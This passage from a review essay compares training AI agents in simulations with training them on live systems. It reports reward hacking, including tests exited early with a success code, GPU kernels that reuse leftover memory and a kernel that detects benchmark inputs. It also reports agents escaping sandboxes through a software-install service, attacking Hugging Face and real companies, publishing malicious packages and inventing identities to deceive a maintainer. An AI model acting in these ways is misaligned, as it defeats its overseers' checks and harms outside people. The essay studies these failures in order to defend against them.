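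| Training | Steps in the original environment | WebShop (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment only | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The DreamGym paper describes training in DreamGym alone as on par with training on 80,000 real steps in WebShop and ALFWorld. That is roughly right for WebShop, but in ALFWorld DreamGym did worse with all three models and both training algorithms tested, by 2 to 9 points. The table lists zero real steps for DreamGym, which leaves out the recorded steps that the simulator learned from. On WebArena, agents trained only in DreamGym succeeded in 9.1 to 14.5 per cent of tasks. That is better than the 4.8 to 7.3 per cent from training on WebArena itself, but far below the 30 per cent given in the paper's text.

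The hybrid result in the last row is more useful. On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents that practised in DreamGym and then trained for 5,000 steps in the original environment beat agents trained for 80,000 steps in the original environment alone in nine of twelve comparisons. Nolfi's robot controllers likewise recovered after a few generations on the real Khepera. Cursor also uses a hybrid procedure for Composer, with simulated coding environments first and customers afterwards, but it has not published a comparison of this kind.

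Chen and colleagues argue that perfect realism matters less in training than varied, informative situations whose outcomes follow from the agent's actions. Their tests support the claim about variety, since success on WebShop fell from 63.9 to 57.3 per cent without newly invented tasks. But when the simulator answered without reasoning first, its descriptions contained more false details and success fell further, to 55.8 per cent, so faithful responses mattered at least as much in this case. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that an agent trained on invented responses may be learning from false rewards, and proposes a test of how accurately a language model can predict the effect of an action when given the environment's rules. Environments with unwritten rules would need a separate test.

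### From copied websites to live ones

People who train agents to use websites have practical reasons to prefer copies to live sites. *Weblica* (2026) reports that an earlier project, WebGym, trained on live sites and had problems with timeouts and software that detects and blocks bots. *LiteResearcher* (2026) calls the noise and instability of the real environment the main obstacle to longer training. It describes a virtual web with the structure of the real one but no connection to it.

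Skills learned on copies carry over to live websites. A four-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning in *WebHarbor* performed about as well on live websites as leading open-source agents. But those agents differ from the model in many ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance it lost by training on copies.

*Fara-1.5* (2026) has a closer comparison. The developers built replicas of four sites, including Apple and GitHub, and recorded a stronger model carrying out tasks on them. They trained two versions of their agent by imitation, without rewards. The first learned from a small set of examples from other sites. The second learned from those examples and the replica recordings, and it did better on the four live sites. However, the second version had more examples than the first, and the developers did not train a version with the same number of recordings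 from the live sites in place of the replica recordings. The agent evidently learned something useful from the replicas, but it might have learned more from recordings of the live sites.

An agent can learn the wrong thing from a faulty copy. If a button on a practice site does nothing, an agent that correctly presses it will fail the task, and training will make the correct action less likely. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) therefore proposes checking automatically generated sites before agents train on them, and compares small agents trained on checked sites with others trained on unchecked ones.

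A simulated site can work perfectly and still lack the pop-ups, cookie requests and network delays of real ones. *WebForge* (2026) adds these to its generated sites because earlier copies such as WebArena left them out. Real sites also get redesigned, so *TimeWarp* (2026) includes several versions of the same sites, which lets an agent practise the same task on different layouts. Both projects increase variety instead of matching one site more exactly, much as Jakobi varied the width of his simulated corridors.

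### Simulated users

An agent that books flights or handles returns has to talk to customers, and trainers usually have a language model play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people. They gave the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and shop customer service, to 451 people and 31 simulated users, who all dealt with the same agent. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with the people and up to 77.8 per cent with the simulated users.

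The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. About 29 per cent of the human messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's, and 15 per cent of the human messages were polite, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. In a small trial, they told one simulator to behave more like the people in their data. Some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 100.

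They also found that the benchmark's automatic score often differed from the customer's judgement. The score is 1 if the shop's database ends up in the expected state, and 0 otherwise. People rated 70.6 per cent of the attempts that scored 0 as successful, and a third of those that scored 1 as unsuccessful or only partly successful. A customer may not know the company's rules, so the human rating is not always right. Still, an agent trained on this score could learn to produce the expected database state in ways that annoy the customer.

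Zhou and colleagues measured agents that were already trained. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. Two language models scored each conversation. Some of the simulated users were ordinary language models told to play a person. Another had learned from a large collection of real chatbot conversations to write like a user.

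They then had 283 people compare the assistants. The assistant that had practised with a role-playing model won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one that had practised with the simulator trained on real conversations won 58.1 per cent against the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent against the one that had practised with the role-playing model. Both leads are modest but exceed the margins of error, which are about four points.

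A larger automated test on 1,024 real conversations produced the same ranking. Role-playing users became more useful when they started with a real person's first message or when their instructions included a trait such as impatience, but they still ranked lower. Using a bigger model for the role-player made little difference, while using a bigger model for the other simulator helped. The gap was widest in creative writing and absent in mathematics and programming, which makes sense because the right answer to a maths problem does not depend on who is asking.

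This is the best evidence here that faithful responses matter. In the search experiment, a simulator trained on real search results was also better for training than a model of the same size that only had instructions. But training on records of real users isn't always enough. UserLM, one of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, was also trained on real chatbot conversations, and it resembled customers less than most general models did. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. In τ-bench the simulated customer has to follow a detailed story, and Zhou and colleagues think that small specialised models are poor at following such instructions.

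### What real consequences could add

Even the people in Zhou's study were paid to follow a script, and none of them would miss a flight if the agent booked the wrong one. Customers with their own money at stake might be less patient or check the booking more carefully.

An agent learns only from its observations and rewards, so a consequence that affects neither can't change what it learns. If deleting a record produces the same message on a copy as on the live system, the agent learns the same thing from both, but the live deletion also destroys a real record. Real consequences can improve training only when somebody notices them and reacts. A programmer who finds that yesterday's edit has broken something will remove it, and Cursor tracks whether edits stay in the code. A tester paid to judge edits might never run the program again and so miss the problem.

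None of these experiments separates that effect from the others, because Cursor's users differ from simulated ones in what they say, what they ask for and what they stand to lose. A fair test would give the same agent and the same tasks to two groups of people, one that cared about the results and one that was acting. The trainers would then train a separate copy of the agent on each group's reactions and compare the copies on new users.

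## Reward hacking and outside harm in realistic training environments

Cursor's customers can undo a bad edit, but coding agents mostly earn their rewards from automatic tests. These tests may accept a wrong answer even when they run on a perfect copy of a company's software. A language model that earns reward for wrong answers is reward hacking, and more realism only sometimes prevents it. Realistic test cases remove the exploits that depend on crude test cases, but they don't fix faults in the scoring program. If the environment has a live connection, an agent seeking a better score can also reach other people's systems.

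### What a model learns from cheating

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also changes in other ways. They told a pretrained model about several ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks on which the cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit before the tests had run, with the exit code that normally means success.

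The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to behave much worse on tests for other bad behaviour, although nothing in the training rewarded that behaviour. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of attempts. In half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to be well behaved.

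Preventing the cheating also prevented the other bad behaviour. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, apparently because the model no longer associated cheating with misbehaving in general. The researchers had described the cheats to the model, so the study does not show how often a model would discover them unaided.

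Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment with 80 of the company's training environments in which a model had cheated during a real training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. After training on these, a Claude model broke out of simulated sandboxes (closed-off virtual computers) and attacked simulated outside companies to complete its tasks. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models went as far. Anthropic found that the model trained to cheat carried out one simulated attack on another company in 38 per cent of runs, while eight other Claude models never did.

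Faulty environments were common in Anthropic's real training too. In April 2026 the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic also used a language model to search its training records for episodes in which a model recognised a rule, argued its way around it and broke it. Late in training, the rate was 2.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 2.5 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both 2026 models. In 42 per cent of the episodes flagged for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, the model's excuse was that the tests wouldn't check. The search would have missed cheating that a model didn't discuss, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

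### Fast kernels that skipped the work

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Faster kernels save money, and developers now use language models to write them. A benchmark called KernelBench runs each new kernel on a real processor, compares its output with that of a reference program and measures the gain in speed. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned to write kernels by reinforcement learning on KernelBench tasks. Because the kernels run on actual hardware, their measured speed doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator, but the program that checks them can still be wrong.

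In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced that its automated kernel writer had achieved very large speed-ups. Other programmers soon found that some of these came from faults in the test program. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) collects 15 ways of cheating on KernelBench from public reports and links two of them to Sakana's kernels. One worked because the correct output was so close to zero that a kernel could pass by returning only zeros.

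The other cheat used leftover memory. The test program first ran the reference program, which wrote the correct answer into a block of the processor's memory. The test program then released that block without erasing it, so the new kernel could receive the same block for its own output, with the correct answer still inside. A kernel that wrote nothing or calculated only part of the answer would then pass. *Kevin* reports this fault in KernelBench and fixes it by running the new kernel before the reference program.

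Leftover charge had a similar effect on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's chips, where a circuit's score could also depend on what had run before it. The leftover memory helped more because it could contain the whole answer, but swapping the order of two steps removed it.

In a more recent case, the reward hacking was almost certainly deliberate. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a kernel that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The benchmark supplied only positive numbers. The kernel checked whether its input matched the benchmark's format and, if it did, returned it unchanged, for a 374-fold speed-up. For any other input, it computed the function correctly. This fits Dharna and colleagues' argument that the abilities of large pretrained models can make old kinds of reward hacking worse.

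That kernel would have failed on more realistic data, because real networks produce negative numbers too. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests each kernel inside the complete software that would use it. It also keeps the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. The paper argues that this design counters all three known types of kernel cheating. But a crude benchmark could also separate the timer from the kernel, because that protection doesn't depend on realism.

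Accurate timing requires repeated runs, and some cheats exploit this. A kernel can save its first answer and return it whenever it receives the same input again. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) moves the data to a slightly different memory address before every run so that the kernel cannot recognise the data by its address. This makes the runs less alike, but it does not bring the test closer to normal use.

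### Agents that reached real systems

The kernel cheats spoiled some benchmark results, but in July 2026 agents looking for the answers to a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They exploited faults in this service to get online and to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes. Over several days they entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems.

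Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board in one week (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). He was one of three outside investigators who worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to the report. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Tasks that may have been impossible contributed heavily to this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They kept going because they had read online that the scoring program also checked whether an agent had used the intended method. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the days of hacking that followed gained them nothing.

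OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents had looked for hidden files and scoring code more and more often during one of the training runs for the main model involved. Training had then reinforced this behaviour, which the company thinks may have contributed to the incident. There had also been warning signs in late May, when an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access and messages between agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

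OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents it found, and a later search turned up a fourth. The agents' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to break out.

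Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in its task. It recognised the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. An unreleased research model decided that it was on a replica of the entire internet and broke into a real system, then stopped when it realised its mistake.

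Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. It revised this view in September 2026 after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually went ahead even when the changes made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence left no doubt.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unaltered reruns. The rate barely changed, to 67 per cent, when the researchers added evidence that the company was real, a record showing that it had existed for years. It fell to 23 per cent when they added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added a direct instruction to keep out.

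The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents live internet access to measure what they could do under realistic conditions. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

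All three organisations changed their procedures. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, began moving agents into more isolated sandboxes, and now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Anthropic paused these tests and some of its training. It also added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to check that the sandbox is sealed and that the task has a solution. AISI no longer grants internet access by default.

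The European Commission's AI Office has also asked both companies for information, Euronews reported in October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests, and that some argue its research exemption applies. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

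### Models that notice a test

In two of Anthropic's incidents, a model mistook real systems for a simulation. A model can also correctly recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort the result in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, or badly because it thinks its actions will have no consequences.

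Artificial settings may affect training in the same way. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that its models may therefore assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that a website was simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The behaviour became rarer as training went on. Anthropic could not find a single cause for the model's biased reasoning, so its suspicion remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a habit that was harmless in training could cause considerable harm on a live system.

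Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations to compare its models. One scenario was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. In others, the model had ordinary programming work that it could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise (%) | Runs with an attempt to escape the sandbox (%) |
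|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Escape attempts became much rarer in the newer models, but severely harmful actions showed no such trend. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed from the hacking exercise, the model's reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake, so the figures cannot show what the model would do if it thought everything was real. The figures are probably also too high, because the language model that ran each scenario was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

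*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed signs of suspecting a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional safety tests as in real use. The paper instead proposes simulating the model's normal work. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), such simulations take the beginnings of real conversations, stripped of identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. In three simulations of this kind, the rates of suspicion were within 2.6 times those in real use. The comparison relies largely on models stating their suspicions, and a model can presumably suspect a test without mentioning it.

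Some tests use a language model to play the user and invent the results of the agent's actions. In these tests, a filter can score each invented step for realism and ask for a new version if the score is too low. Testers can also give the agent the instructions and tools of the real product. A method called LURE replays a real working session and adds the test question at the end.

A model may suspect a test because the task is unusual, even if the environment is perfectly realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers summarised ordinary jobs that AISI staff had given to a coding agent and ran them again in the test environment. If a model suspects a test during one of these jobs, the environment is probably the cause, since the job itself is genuine. But many safety tests involve high-stakes situations that models rarely encounter in real use, so a well-informed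 model could reasonably be suspicious in any environment.

The set-up of a test can also change the results without the model noticing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure in the same hacking test. With ChatGPT's usual instructions and software around the model, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. Testers leave out such protections to find the limits of what a model can do, so their results may greatly overstate the risk to ordinary customers, but the tests themselves can still harm outsiders such as Hugging Face.

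### Realistic copies without a way out

A sealed sandbox protects outsiders, but agents can recognize it because websites are missing or because messages read as if a language model wrote them. Live access removes these signs but puts outsiders at risk. Anthropic's tests combined the disadvantages of both, because the agents could reach real systems but were told in their instructions that everything was simulated.

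A realistic copy with no outside connection is a compromise. If the agent misbehaves, nobody outside gets hurt, and the trainers can reset the copy and try again. They can also set up temptations that would be irresponsible on a live system. Anthropic, for example, takes an existing task, makes it impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure.

To test this kind of training, Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it on a wider range of such environments. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The version Anthropic had chosen scored 4.1. The company had left early environments of this type out of its training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. The scores come from simulated tests, so they have the same weakness as the figures in the table.

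Keeping a copy sealed is hard when the agent needs anything from outside. OpenAI's agents got online through a service meant for installing software. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. A copy without such a service would have been safer, but useless for tasks that need new software, unless somebody had stored every package in advance.

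Other people are harder to simulate. An agent that tries to deceive a software maintainer will learn, or reveal, something different if the maintainer is a language model that accepts poor excuses than it would with a human maintainer. Testers can hire people to play the maintainer, but only for a small share of the thousands of runs that training requires.

Better copies might even encourage the mistake that Anthropic's research model made. The more convincing the simulations an agent has seen, the less it can rely on realistic details to judge whether a system is real. It would be safer if the agent behaved the same way whether or not it thought the system was real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the agent does have access.

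## How far the comparison between circuits and agents holds

The warning that researchers draw from evolved circuits for AI agents rests on three premises:

1. A search can use anything that affects its score, whether or not the designer had it in mind.
2. The real world contains more such things than any model of it does.
3. Training an agent is a search of this kind.

If the comparison holds, an agent that trains on a live system may learn to use parts of the system or its surroundings that its trainers never considered.

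The premises don't imply that live training produces more exploits than simulation. A simulation leaves things out, but it also contains things the world lacks, such as fireballs that vanish when the player moves. And a search doesn't find every exploit. Layzell's radios, for example, could evolve only because his formula also rewarded weak noise.

The premises do imply that training in the real world leaves more room for harm than training in simulation. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that simulated worlds usually contain little beyond what the task needs, such as a wheeled robot, some walls and a light switch. The robot can't break anything valuable because nothing valuable is there, and a bad first attempt at a fitness function wastes only time and computing. Lehman calls this a "protective buffer", and training in the real world removes it.

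The third premise has good support, because different algorithms have found similar exploits. Dharna and colleagues give the example of Karl Sims, who in the 1990s evolved simulated creatures for speed and got tall, rigid ones that fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced bodies that fell over in much the same way. This suggests that such exploits come more from the environment and the score than from the algorithm.

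### How strongly researchers draw the lesson

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* suggests that experience with evolution may be a "training ground" for intuitions about incentives, which could help people design safer rewards for AI agents. It also advises experimenters to look for loopholes as an adversary would and to supervise evolution carefully in real systems.

Dharna and colleagues go further, writing that optimisation can exploit "every available degree of freedom" in its environment, and that a system that can reach its goal by leaving its sandbox will do so. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent.

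The evidence better supports the modest version of the claim. Both papers collect surprising results, in one case chosen from 90 submissions, so they show that many methods find exploits but not how often. "Will" is too strong where counts exist, because half of Layzell's runs produced true oscillators and AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against outsiders in only 10 of 122 runs.

### A circuit's chip and an agent's surroundings

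Thompson's circuit was part of the chip he tested it on, but an agent's policy consists of numbers, the weights of its neural network, which give practically the same results on any suitable computer. Nobody has to worry that a refund agent will fail because a data centre has replaced its processors. (A policy built into an optical chip would be an exception.)

Differences between chips therefore correspond to differences between environments. Moving a circuit to a second chip is like moving an agent to another shop whose software arranges the same pages differently. The lesson about portability is weaker for agents, because trainers can copy much software exactly. The lesson of the radio is unaffected, since the PCs were never part of the circuit.

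Exploits are in one respect more serious in agents than in circuits. A circuit that depends on a quirk of one chip may fail on other chips, which limits the damage it can do. But a company can run the same agent weights in thousands of places at once, and a fault in a widely used program is the same in every copy, so an exploit that an agent learns on one copy may work on all of them.

### Blind mutation and prior knowledge

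Random mutation and selection can move a network's weights in the same direction as gradient training, which calculates which way to change each weight. Suppose a network's error falls as one of its weights rises. Random mutations raise and lower that weight equally often, but if the program keeps only the changes that reduce the error, the weight drifts upwards, as it would under gradient training.

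*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that evolving a whole neural network by mutation can match training it by gradient descent, using a rule that accepts or rejects each mutation with a certain probability. The match is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations, but it also appears in numerical tests with larger ones. Thompson's mutations were not small in this sense, because a single flipped bit could rewire a cell.

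A reinforcement learning algorithm can calculate how to make an action more likely, but its only information about the action's value is the reward. It can't distinguish a reward for good work from one produced by a fault in the scoring program. Genetic algorithms have the same limitation, so this part of the lesson from evolved circuits also applies to AI agents.

Training with gradients may even make reward hacking worse. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes training language models with billions of weights by changing the weights at random, without calculating gradients. When the goal was to make answers concise, this method was less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. If that held generally, reward hacking would be a bigger problem for agents than experience with evolution suggests. However, the result concerns one task, and evolution strategies find exploits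 too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that a team at the University of Freiburg used them to train a player for the Atari game Q\*bert. The player found an unknown bug that raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

The starting point probably matters more than the method of search. Thompson began with random bits, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people want and often tries the intended solution first. Training reinforces only what the model tries, so an exploit it never tries can't become more common, which weakens the lesson from evolved circuits. But the model's training text also covers test files and exit codes, so it may try exploits that random changes would take a very long time to reach.

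Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft experiment which shows that the choice of human examples can determine whether an agent exploits a glitch. The glitch let players make an item appear in their inventory without crafting it, and the reward program counted this as success. An agent that had first learned from a broad collection of human play used the glitch and failed to progress towards a pickaxe. An agent that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, when people usually make basic tools, did not use the glitch. The researchers thought this agent had learned the proper method more firmly.

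In the dungeon game NetHack, prior knowledge seems to have helped an agent find an exploit. The agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, and part of its reward came from a language model's assessment of progress in the game. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time, more often than any earlier agent, by eating a mould that causes hallucinations and waiting until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led the agent to explore more of the game.

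Training a model to have good values beforehand may not be enough either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave an open model, gpt-oss-20b, a character based on rules or values, then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat despite the character training.

Prior knowledge can at least make exploits easier to understand. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and used a program to rewrite its instructions until it earned more reward. The new instructions described the exploits in plain language. When the researchers deleted those passages, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate gains. Nobody could have edited Thompson's circuit like this, since two specialists never fully explained how it worked. Circuits are therefore a poor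 guide to how hard an agent's exploits will be to understand, at least when the agent learns through written instructions.

### One task or many

Layzell's circuits had a single task, while people expect an agent to do many, so the comparison is weaker for exploits that depend on a quirk of one environment. If only one training environment in a hundred has a certain fault, a habit that works there and fails elsewhere will lower the total reward. A large network can learn to use the habit only where it works if it can tell the environments apart.

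Experience with circuits understates the problem when an agent learns general habits, such as looking for the scoring code. That habit can raise an agent's score in any environment with a carelessly written test, and Anthropic found problems in more than a tenth of its environments. A circuit also has no other behaviour that an exploit could damage, whereas Anthropic's model became worse in several ways after it learned to cheat on programming tasks.

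### Behaviour that depends on a test

Unlike a circuit, a language model can represent the fact that it is being tested. But an evolving program can behave differently during a test without representing that fact. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* gives an example from Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves.

Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them.

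Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Such an organism would have passed ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

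Selection did not favour anything similar in Layzell's circuits, because nothing they did outside the test affected their survival. Ofria's organisms benefited from copying themselves quickly once the test was over. Unlike either, a language model may recognise a test it has never met before from what it has read. This difference strengthens the lesson, and it means a test's success with circuits is no evidence that it will work on agents.

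### Objections to arguments from evolution

Some researchers doubt that evolution can teach anything about machine learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly outpace the methods for controlling them, as human abilities suddenly grew quickly after a long period of slow evolution.

Pope attributes the human leap to people beginning to pass on what they learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. In other animals, nearly all of this learning is lost when the individual dies, and only small genetic changes remain. Culture let humans keep some of it. AI developers don't train a model for billions of steps and then discard the result after each small change to its design, so Pope sees no similar wasted learning that an AI could start to use.

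He concludes more generally that an event is no evidence about AI if people understand the mechanism behind it and that mechanism is absent from AI development. He gives the example of a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers learn nothing about the safety of their own cars from those explosions.

Critics replied that the rule is too strict. They argued that many researchers would have been less worried about AI if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily and people had cared mainly about having descendants, so the actual history should count as some evidence for worry. They also doubted that the mechanism is absent, since AIs that help train their successors would pass on what they have learned.

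The comparison mostly passes Pope's test. Circuits and agents are both selected by a score, and in both cases the score sometimes measures the wrong thing. Ordinary agents lack the slow physical effect that timed Thompson's circuit, so conclusions that depend on it don't apply to them. Pope was writing about biological evolution, which shapes brains that then do their own learning, whereas a genetic algorithm shapes the circuit directly, as training shapes a policy.

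Another dispute about biological evolution hardly arises with circuits. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was a great success by evolution's own measure, because it vastly increased the number of humans. People can disagree about this because nobody specified a goal for evolution. Layzell specified a 25 kHz oscillator, so the radio that evolved was clearly not what he wanted.

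In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character called Simplicia objects that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. Thompson's result partly supports her, since he did get his tone discriminator. Her objection is compatible with the lesson from circuits, which is only that a high score doesn't prove success.

### Predictions that could fail

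The comparison would be more useful if it made a testable prediction about agents, such as that varying the training conditions prevents more exploits than making the environment more faithful. To test this, trainers could plant the same faults in four versions of an environment: crude, more faithful, more varied, and both more faithful and more varied. They would train a copy of the same model in each for the same number of steps, then count the exploits in new environments, using a check that played no part in training. The prediction would be wrong if added fidelity prevented at least as many exploits as added variety.

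The four versions would have to be equally difficult. Varied conditions usually make a task harder, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that most of the five finished models it tested on text games cheated more as the games got harder. The model should also have no earlier practice at cheating. For this reason, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, from before developers routinely applied reinforcement learning to tasks with automatically checked answers.

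The second premise implies that an agent should find more exploits when its surroundings contain more things it doesn't need. Trainers could test this safely with two sealed copies of an office system, one containing only what the task requires and the other also containing unused services, old files and a message board. If agents cheated equally often in both, the number of things in the real world would matter less than the radio example suggests.

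If exploits come mainly from the environment and the score, the training algorithm should make little difference to how often models cheat. To test this, trainers could train copies of one model, some with evolution strategies and others with reinforcement learning, until they earned the same reward, and then compare how often they cheated. The result on concise answers suggests the prediction may fail.

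Moving an agent to new software should resemble moving a circuit to a new part of the chip. Thompson's population of circuits lost a little performance when moved and recovered within 100 generations. An agent trained on one shop's website should do worse on another's, then recover with much less practice than a copy without that training would need. If both needed the same amount, training on the first website would not have helped the agent learn the second.

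The comparison with Ofria's organisms leads to a prediction about checks for cheating. To test it, trainers could give one group of agents programming tasks with a known shortcut and penalise the shortcut only when the computer's clock shows a weekend. A second group would get the same number of penalties on random days. If the comparison holds, the first group should learn to take the shortcut on weekdays and avoid it at weekends, even if the agents never mention the date in their reasoning. The prediction would be wrong if the first group avoided the shortcut all week.
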